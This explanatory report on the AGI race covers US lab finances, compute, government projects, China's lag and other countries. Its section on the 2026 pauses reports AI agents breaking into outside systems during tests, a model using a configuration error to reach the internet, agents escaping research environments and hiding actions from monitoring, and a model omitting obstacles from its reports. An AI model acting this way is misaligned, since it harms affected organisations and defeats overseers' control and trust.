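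Google and Meta can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on customers and investors, and so far have had plenty of both. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and its share sale in November raised more than $107 billion, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale valued the company at around $1.5 trillion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

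Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has raised. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's reading of the company's prospectus, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the share sale. The company can pay for this only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and Mowshowitz notes that growth slowed in the third quarter.

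The ranking by compute may already have changed since the end of 2025, when Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026. OpenAI expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. SpaceXAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Anthropic's total a year earlier.

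### How often the lead changes

Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models set a new record on the ECI. OpenAI made 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. Meta and xAI never held the record. The median record lasted 48 days.

This makes the lead look less stable than it was, because OpenAI often broke its own record. The lead passed between companies only nine times. From 29 February 2024 to 9 June 2026, OpenAI held it for about 80% of the days, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%. Google's two spells in the lead lasted 16 and 23 days. Before Claude Fable 5 took the record on 9 June, OpenAI had regained it within 12 weeks each time it lost it.

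OpenAI's record scores do not show that it has an 80% chance of being first to AGI. Epoch's 90% ranges typically extend about three points on either side of a top model's score, and three points is two and a half months of progress at the current rate. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by only 0.8 points, or three weeks. Several of OpenAI's records were similarly narrow, and some came from "Pro" versions, which use more compute for each answer. OpenAI also had much more compute than Anthropic for most of the period, and it may no longer have that advantage.

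Based on this record, OpenAI is the sensible choice for a single company, but with low confidence. It is much safer to say that if one of the present leaders develops the first AGI, it will be OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Even that is a guess about which system will be best when one is first good enough to count as AGI.

### Released models and internal models

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but developers often have better ones. Some models go only to selected customers. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations that pass its checks. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards. Other models stay inside the company. OpenAI had tested GPT-6.1 Astra by late September 2026 but decided not to release it, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from another unreleased model.

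OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with GPT-6.2, has a chapter on internal deployment, the use of a model by its developer's own staff. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it is "deploying externally" that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That threshold is part of OpenAI's scale for how far a model could speed up AI research. The statement does not rule out that an internal model met the threshold earlier.

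A company that had just trained an AGI would have good reasons to keep it to itself for a while. Safety tests take weeks, and a release would let rivals distil the model. The AGI may also be more valuable for research than for serving customers. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's central plan is to "close the loop", so that its AI builds better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company with that plan would want to use an AGI to develop the next model as soon as it could.

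The company might also not know at first that it had developed AGI. Testing whether a model can do most of what skilled people do takes longer than running a benchmark, especially for tasks that take weeks.

But a developer that waits may lose customers to a faster rival, and both OpenAI and Anthropic need revenue. Anthropic now also has to report regularly to shareholders, although it can still withhold many technical results. Thousands of employees would also have some idea of what was going on.

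A few outsiders might learn of an AGI before the public does. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review in 2026. American intelligence agencies have asked for a greater role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. The public may have to wait longer. OpenAI restarted its most advanced training on 1 October 2026 but did not announce this until 23 October. Given that three-week delay, it seems quite possible that a company could keep an AGI secret from the public for two or three months. Keeping it secret for much longer would be hard for a company with so many staff and such close competitors.

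### Whether the government has a project of its own

No American agency is publicly known to train frontier models. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission can only recommend, and no public programme of that kind has followed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), who quote the commission in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose the idea, partly because only one side can win a race and it might not be the United States.

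The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is probably the closest thing the US government has to an AGI project. President Trump ordered it in November 2025, comparing its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. It is meant to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that AI can speed up scientific research. It could produce useful models for physics or materials science, but AGI isn't its goal.

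The Pentagon mostly buys AI from companies. Patell and Guest mention military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. At $2 per chip-hour, $200 million would pay for less than a third of a training run of Grok 4's size, not counting experiments or staff. These awards give the military access to models and perhaps some influence over them, but they are much too small to finance AGI development.

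Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is a committee, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* states that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. Clayton, its chairman, is a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission. His vice-chairs are the Pentagon's chief of research and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. The Force has no disclosed budget. It has 120 days to write a report, which would be due around the start of February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

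The Force's reported charter covers risks to banks, energy, transport and water, among other things, and asks whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that Congress has not authorised the Force. Congress also controls federal spending, so the Force could not become a large AGI project without its support. The Force could still recommend one, as Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

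The US government's use of "superintelligence" can be confusing, because an order Trump signed on 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". When he told a summit in November that the United States was the world leader in superintelligence, he was talking about AI in general, not claiming that the country had AGI.

### What a state project would have to take over

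The government could try to build AGI by taking over one or more companies. If Congress agreed, it could afford to spend several times the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or very roughly $30 billion today.

Chips would be harder to obtain. Taking over OpenAI would give the government the company's researchers, weights, training software and research records, but not the data centres, which OpenAI mostly rents. The government would also have to take over the rental contracts or requisition the hardware. It has some powers to help with this, including under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other orders.

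Keeping researchers would be harder still, because the government can't easily make people stay, even if it can make their company accept an order. A group of researchers left OpenAI over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic. Some of the best people at a nationalised laboratory might leave too, and researchers who aren't American citizens might not get security clearances.

The state would gain something by combining the companies. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an advantage of that size is worth

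12 × ln(3.5) / ln(15) ≈ 5.6 months

A merged project would also avoid duplicate experiments and combine five sets of unpublished methods, which this calculation leaves out. But the chips are of several incompatible kinds, spread across many sites, and the government would have to cut off the customers who use a large share of them. A takeover could also slow research while lawyers, security officers and new managers sorted out who was in charge. If this delayed the work by more than about half a year, the project could reach AGI later than OpenAI would have on its own.

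For this reason, the government would probably do better to leave the work to a company and pay for access, at least until AGI was very close. Patell and Guest point out that defence contractors already make many American military systems, and they expect the government could buy strategic AI capabilities the same way. They also think the government and AI companies may become more closely intertwined. If the government bought access, a company would still be the first to build AGI, although the government might control it first.

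### What a secret project would leave to see

A secret government project is harder to rule out. Suppose it had computing power equal to a million H100s, a little less than Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That would take roughly 250,000 of the chips Nvidia sells in 2026, which would cost about $10 billion at $40,000 each. This is around a tenth of what the United States spends on all its intelligence agencies in a year, and hiding it in secret budgets would be difficult but not impossible.

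The chips might not attract much notice. A million H100-equivalents is only about 4% of Nvidia's output in 2026, and Epoch can't identify the owners of an even larger share of the world's chips. The project's electricity use would be harder to hide. At the efficiency of OpenAI's data centres, it would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Satellites can photograph the substations and cooling equipment at a site that size, and the local utility would have to know about it. The government could split the project among several military bases, but links between distant sites would make large training runs slower and more complicated.

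The absence of researchers from their usual work might also reveal the project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar silence would be less informative today because the leading AI companies already publish little about how they train their models. But colleagues would almost certainly notice if several hundred well-known researchers left their jobs at once.

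Hiding a project inside a company would be much easier. OpenAI or Google could set aside part of an existing data centre for a classified programme and give a few dozen employees clearances. With no new building, unusual chip order or obvious departures, outsiders tracking chips, power and staff would see no change. But the project would still depend on the company's methods and hardware, so the government would not be a separate contender. A secret project that was both independent of the companies and ahead of them seems very unlikely.

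### The pauses of 2026

American developers could also lose time by stopping. OpenAI stopped twice in 2026, both times because its models had got out of control.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gives two reasons for slowing down: this incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest on OpenAI's scale. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says it stopped one part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August.

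Anthropic found that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during badly configured tests. At the end of August it said it had stopped its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It released Fable 5.2 in November, so it did not stop developing models for long.

OpenAI paused a second time in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped reinforcement learning on its most capable models and barred its own staff from using them. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments, and they found ways to move between systems and reach the internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed both training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after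 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that training now runs without internet access. METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not checked the fixes.

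OpenAI's pauses have ended. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. The new model is not clearly safer. OpenAI reports that it did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Another incident and another pause would not be surprising.

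These pauses set OpenAI back only slightly. At 14 points a year, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points on the ECI, much less than the uncertainty in any single score. But a delay that short could decide which American company is first if two are very close, since Google once held the record for only 16 days. Pauses would also set a company back further if AI sped up research. At ten times today's pace, 11 days of progress would equal almost four months at the current rate.

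Longer pauses would probably need an agreement or a law. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that pacing development would make sense. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone, apart from letting outside evaluators into the company, and OpenAI has the same reason not to. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to every American developer above the threshold, so it might not change their order much. The present administration seems unlikely to impose it, since Trump promised at the November summit to oppose "anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

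A shortage of money could slow OpenAI and Anthropic more than any of these pauses did. WLRN reports that the Nasdaq, the American stock index with the most technology companies, fell more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's listing, partly because investors doubted that spending on AI would pay off. If investors stopped financing the two companies, Anthropic could not meet commitments of $800 billion, and OpenAI would have trouble paying for its planned growth. Google could fund its AI work with profits from its other businesses and take back chips it now rents to Anthropic, so a crash might well move the lead from one American company to another.

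## China: how far behind it is, and what could put it ahead

A crash or a long pause in the United States would help China only if a Chinese developer were close enough to take advantage of it. Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models from six weeks to eight months behind. The estimates vary mostly because people measure different things.

### The developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are start-ups that mainly build AI models. The other leading Chinese developers are large technology companies that can pay for research with money from their other businesses.

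| Developer | Main business | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | AI models | V4 Pro (April 2026), V4.1 Flash (September) |
| Moonshot | AI models | Kimi K3 (July), Kimi K3.1 Pro (by late November) |
| Zhipu | AI models | GLM-5.3 (August), GLM-5.4 (November) |
| Alibaba | Online shopping and cloud computing | Qwen3.8-Max (previewed in July) |
| ByteDance | TikTok and other apps | Dola-Seed-2.0 (by March) |
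| Tencent | WeChat and games | Hunyuan series |
| Xiaomi | Phones and cars | MiMo series |

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens in China. The best Chinese model does change often. Kimi K3 was probably the strongest in July, GLM-5.3 tied with it on one index in August, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the highest-ranked Chinese model on a different test in September. This makes the most likely Chinese winner harder to name than the most likely American one.

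These companies have much less money than their American rivals. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The start-ups lose money and have to keep releasing models to attract investors, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

### How far behind they are

American models have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have been seven months behind on average over that period, with a range of four to 14 months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, about five months after OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. The uncertainty range for Qwen3-Max's score is 140 to 153, so the average lag over many models is more reliable than the lag of any one.

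CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested only cybersecurity, put V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% performance gap between US and Chinese models in March 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

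### Why the measures disagree

#### Percentages and user votes

Stanford's 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 had about 40 fewer. On the usual chess formula, the chance that a voter prefers Claude is

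1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

Claude's expected share of votes depends only on the difference in points. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, Claude would still win 56% of votes, but the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. The percentage gap therefore means very little and can't be converted into months. By the same measure, DeepSeek's R1 trailed the best American model by 0.4% in February 2025, so the American lead had grown by the time of the "near-parity" headline.

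Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The 3% is the difference between V4.1 Flash's score of 81.1 on LiveBench and the best Anthropic model's 83.4. This estimate has a similar problem, because scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, and a few points there can take a long time to gain.

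Voters also judge models on what they can easily see, and someone comparing two web pages wouldn't notice that a model is weak at hard security work. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week after its release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it was far behind on such work. The testers gave it 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks. It never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

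#### Public and held-out tests

In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models released about two months earlier. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Much of the disagreement comes from tests whose questions are not public.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
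| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Not public | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 44% | 60% | 78% |

Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions may leak into its training data. V4 Pro may also be worse at puzzles and long software jobs, whether or not the questions are public.

To get from scores to months, CAISI gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

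chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI picks the values that best fit all the results, giving each of five subject areas equal weight, and then finds when American models had the same ability. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls on China, so it has some stake in the result. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

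#### The mix of tests

Even for a single model, the estimated lag can vary several-fold with the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index is agent tasks and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The ECI includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. The ECI is the better guide to AGI, because AGI has to be good at nearly everything.

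The gap on the Artificial Analysis index has also grown since the summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both scored 60 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. Ahmed reports that by late November Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The index's method changed in September, which may explain part of the increase.

#### Looking backwards and looking forwards

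All of these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, and it differs a lot from the lag when the leader has just made a jump.

That happened in cybersecurity. AISI measured a lag of six to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, which later fell to four to seven months. After that fall, one technology executive told NDTV that there would soon be no gap. But the American models that AISI had matched with the Chinese ones dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag was back to six to seven months in August,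 when measured with GLM-5.3.

The forward-looking gap matters more in a race, because it is roughly how long the leader could go without improving before a rival caught up. Extending the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. His range was about nine to 14 months. He made this forecast in July, before the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad.

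#### Release dates and internal dates

It is also debatable which date to use for an American model when measuring the lag. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, Anthropic announced it on 7 April, and the public got a model of similar ability, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Counting from June instead of February shortens China's lag by three and a half months. Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner after training than American developers do, which is partly why ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead.

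In mid-2026, China seems to have been about five to eight months behind by release date, and perhaps two months more by internal date. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses six months for Kimi K3, and at least four. The lag had probably grown by December, since three American companies had released new flagships in November while Zhipu's was late.

### Whether China is trying to be first

Several Chinese founders and executives say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in 2025 that it was his company's main objective. When Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Fable by early 2027, Zhipu's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long".

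The government's published plans put more weight on using AI than on AGI. A 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents among people and businesses by 2027, and 90% by 2030. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Beijing's priorities and the industry's constraints have led developers to compete on kinds of progress other than AGI.

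Low cost is one of them. A run of AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far. China also leads in installing robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's overall strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting models that are a year or two behind while its chip industry catches up, and putting them to work in factories and weapons sooner than America does.

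Beijing's policies on chips and models fit this reading better than they fit a sprint to AGI. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would want every good chip it could get, yet Beijing has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to help Chinese chipmakers. It also lets companies publish the weights of their best models, which American rivals can then study. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, attributes this mostly to strategic blindness about how powerful AI could become, and partly to a shortage of chips for serving customers.

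But China may be following because it has no better option. Zhipu designed its delayed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Companies that had given up on the frontier would be unlikely to use scarce compute on models that large. The developers seem to want AGI more than the government does, and the government could change its mind.

### What the party-state can make companies do

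If it did, it would have many ways to influence them. Companies need official clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Large private firms have Communist Party committees, and in 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a board seat. The authorities stopped a share sale by Alibaba's sister company Ant in 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the next year. They also finance chipmakers and advise companies on which chips to buy.

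These powers are better suited to stopping and redirecting companies than to speeding up research. The authorities reportedly encouraged DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, but the attempt failed and delayed the company. Although Beijing could order Alibaba to hand over its data centres, it could not get another idea as good as reasoning models by ordering researchers to produce one.

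### Enough chips at home

The simplest way for China to take the lead would be to make enough chips of its own. But Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and memory is still scarce. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of the high-bandwidth memory CXMT makes is usable.

In the meantime, China is losing access to foreign compute. IFP estimates that rented chips abroad supply nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth. Under American guidance of 1 December, some data centres that already rent to Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

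The effects differ by company. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and have priority for the best Chinese ones. But Tencent's president has said that training will slow, and Wu thinks Alibaba's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Moonshot is more exposed because it rents most of its compute and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all foreign compute, the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, according to a person familiar with the company cited in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Kimi K4 might then come out around the middle of 2027. At its recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, the American frontier would gain another seven points for every six months of delay.

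These forecasts come from unnamed insiders and assume the rule works. Moonshot is looking to rent chips in Europe, and middlemen might lease capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could also enter China if Beijing allowed it.

Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's technology industry, told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, China would stay in the race, but it would need far more chip factories to take the lead. Based on the available production forecasts, Chinese chips alone can't give it the lead before 2030.

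### One national project

China could also concentrate the compute it already has. Suppose the government gave a single developer half of the estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 1.4 million. OpenAI, which used 1.7 million at the end of 2025, would then have had only about 1.2 times as much, and the formula for converting compute into time gives a lead of

12 × ln(1.2) / ln(15) ≈ 1 month

A 16-fold advantage is worth 12 months by the same formula. On paper, pooling would have removed almost all of the American lead.

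Pooling China's compute would remove less of the US lead now. If OpenAI has 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2026, it will have the equivalent of at least 4.5 to 5.5 million H100s. China might have the equivalent of 5.9 million in total after a very good year, and a Chinese project with half of that would be two to three months behind OpenAI.

These figures are too favourable to China, because Beijing can't requisition the chips that its companies rent abroad. The remaining chips are scattered and of many kinds, so they would be hard to combine for one training run. The project would also need time for experiments before its first large run. Washington might respond by pooling American chips, and the five largest American developers together had 3.5 times OpenAI's compute.

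The government would also have to pick the right developer. In 2023 few officials would have chosen DeepSeek, a small offshoot of a hedge fund, over Alibaba or Baidu. Part of China's strength comes from having several groups try different ideas and copy what works, and a single project would lose much of that variety. No such project is publicly known. Still, a single project is probably the fastest way for China to get close to the lead, because it doesn't depend on new factories.

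### A new method

Kimi K3 revived the hope that a small team could make up for a lack of chips. A week before its release, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Moonshot, which developed the model, has about 300 employees, and SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, conceded that their talent and research made up for a lot of the deficit in computing power. Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results.

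Moonshot says its main architectural changes make Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute and data into capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. Kimi K2 came out a year earlier, and the usual estimate is that the whole field becomes about three times as efficient each year. Better data and training may have brought Moonshot's total gain above 2.5, so it could well be keeping pace with the field, but the figure isn't evidence that it is improving faster. Mowshowitz attributes many of the gains to Kimi K3's size and notes that its preliminary ECI score is exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

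Kimi K3 is good evidence that Chinese researchers can invent useful methods, but nothing released so far comes close to the 16-fold efficiency gain that would offset the American advantage in compute.

### An American slowdown

China could also catch up if the United States slowed down. Amodei wants companies to pace AI development, but Qian quotes him as saying this will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If US companies slow down by more than their lead, Amodei expects Chinese projects to pull ahead. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, concluded that "every month counts" because he put the US lead at six to nine months.

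ChinaTalk replies that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models, data and methods. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without that learning. As Chinese developers get closer to the frontier, they have less left to copy and have to rely more on their own compute.

A simple calculation gives a range for how long China would take to catch up if all American developers stopped and Chinese compute kept growing at its old rate. It would take six to seven months if copying kept its full value, and 13 to 14 if copying were worth nothing once the Americans stopped. If the Americans slowed to half speed instead, both times would double, to roughly 13 and 27 months.

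According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would erase a good part of the United States' lead, but probably not all of it. Longer safety tests before release would reduce the lead less, because American companies would keep improving their models in private while Chinese companies had fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI without first getting an agreement from China.

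That conclusion seems right for short delays. OpenAI's 2026 pauses lasted two weeks or less, and even the 90-day wait Amodei proposed is much shorter than the lead. Repeated waits are riskier, since three 90-day waits in a row would take nine months. The argument also depends on how much Chinese developers gain from copying. If Lambert and Millidge are right that distillation matters less than Anthropic claims, a slowdown would hold China back less. The longest safe delay would then be closer to six months than to 13, and theft would shorten it further.

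The limit also assumes that China does nothing new in response. If Beijing pooled its chips and cut the lead to two or three months, one 90-day wait could erase it.

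## Countries other than the United States and China

A long American slowdown would also give developers in other countries time to catch up, but they start further back than the Chinese companies. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, count a country as hosting no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 FLOP by 30 July 2026. They took the threshold from California's Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier models, and relied on other people's published estimates of training compute.

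They used the test to choose which jurisdictions to study, so all twenty lack a frontier developer. The twenty include the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the European Union as a whole. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold. The sample leaves out Saudi Arabia and Russia, where no developer is publicly known to have crossed the threshold either.

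The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is low by 2026 standards, at a fifth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of that size that worked the first time would cost about $140 million, which several of these countries' companies could afford. A country that has not reached the threshold is therefore well behind, and even a company that reached it now would still be far from the lead.

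The table compares the main candidates. The last two columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Country | Developers and models | Main strengths | Main shortages |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Google DeepMind (Gemini), owned by Google | Researchers | Compute under British control, cheap electricity |
| France | Mistral AI (Mistral Large 4) | Researchers, nuclear power | Compute, capital |
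| Rest of the EU | Few general-purpose developers | ASML, universities, public supercomputers | Venture capital, cheap electricity |
| Canada | Cohere (Command) | Researchers, hydropower | Compute, capital |
| Israel | AI21 Labs (Jamba) | Researchers, chip designers | Compute |
| Japan | SoftBank, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI | Capital, chipmaking equipment and materials | A leading model, cheap electricity |
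| South Korea | LG (EXAONE), SK Telecom, Upstage | Memory makers, large chip orders | A large AI laboratory |
| Singapore | AI Singapore (SEA-LION) | Capital, skilled immigrants | Land, electricity |
| UAE | Technology Innovation Institute (Falcon) | Capital, energy | Researchers, free access to chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain (ALLaM) | Capital, energy | Researchers, free access to chips |
| India | Sarvam AI | Engineers, a huge market | Compute, research funding |
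| Russia | Sber (GigaChat), Yandex | Mathematicians, energy | Chips, researchers who have left |

### DeepMind in London

The United Kingdom is the only one of these countries with a leading laboratory on its territory, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. DeepMind's recent models were very probably trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, although Google doesn't publish the figures. Britain therefore belongs in the sample only if DeepMind counts as part of Google in California.

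In a race to AGI, London-based DeepMind should count as American. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its Californian research group, in 2023. At the end of 2025, DeepMind used computing power equivalent to about 1.6 million H100 chips, mostly from Google's own chips. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips and about 0.3% of the computing power DeepMind used.

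People working in London could well build the first AGI, but an American company would own it. If the British government took over DeepMind's London offices, it would get some of the researchers and perhaps a copy of the weights, but not the staff in California or most of the chips.

### National companies

A country could instead support a company of its own. France has come furthest with this, but the French company Mistral's Large 4 model scores only about 38 on the Artificial Analysis index. The leading model scored 58 in September 2026, and the best Chinese model scored 47 in late November.

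*Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European models six to 12 months behind American and Chinese ones. It estimates that Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%. By this estimate, the United States has about 15 times Europe's capacity, which is equivalent to a 12-month lead if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A European developer's actual disadvantage is larger, because it shares the computing capacity in Europe with American cloud companies and many other users.

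EU start-ups attract only 6% of the world's AI venture funding, Negele and colleagues report, and Europe loses much of its best AI talent to American companies with more capital. Each problem makes the other worse. Mistral's September 2025 funding round, led by the lithography company ASML, raised €1.7 billion, about 4% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. With less money, Mistral can buy fewer chips, which gives researchers who want to run large experiments a reason to go elsewhere.

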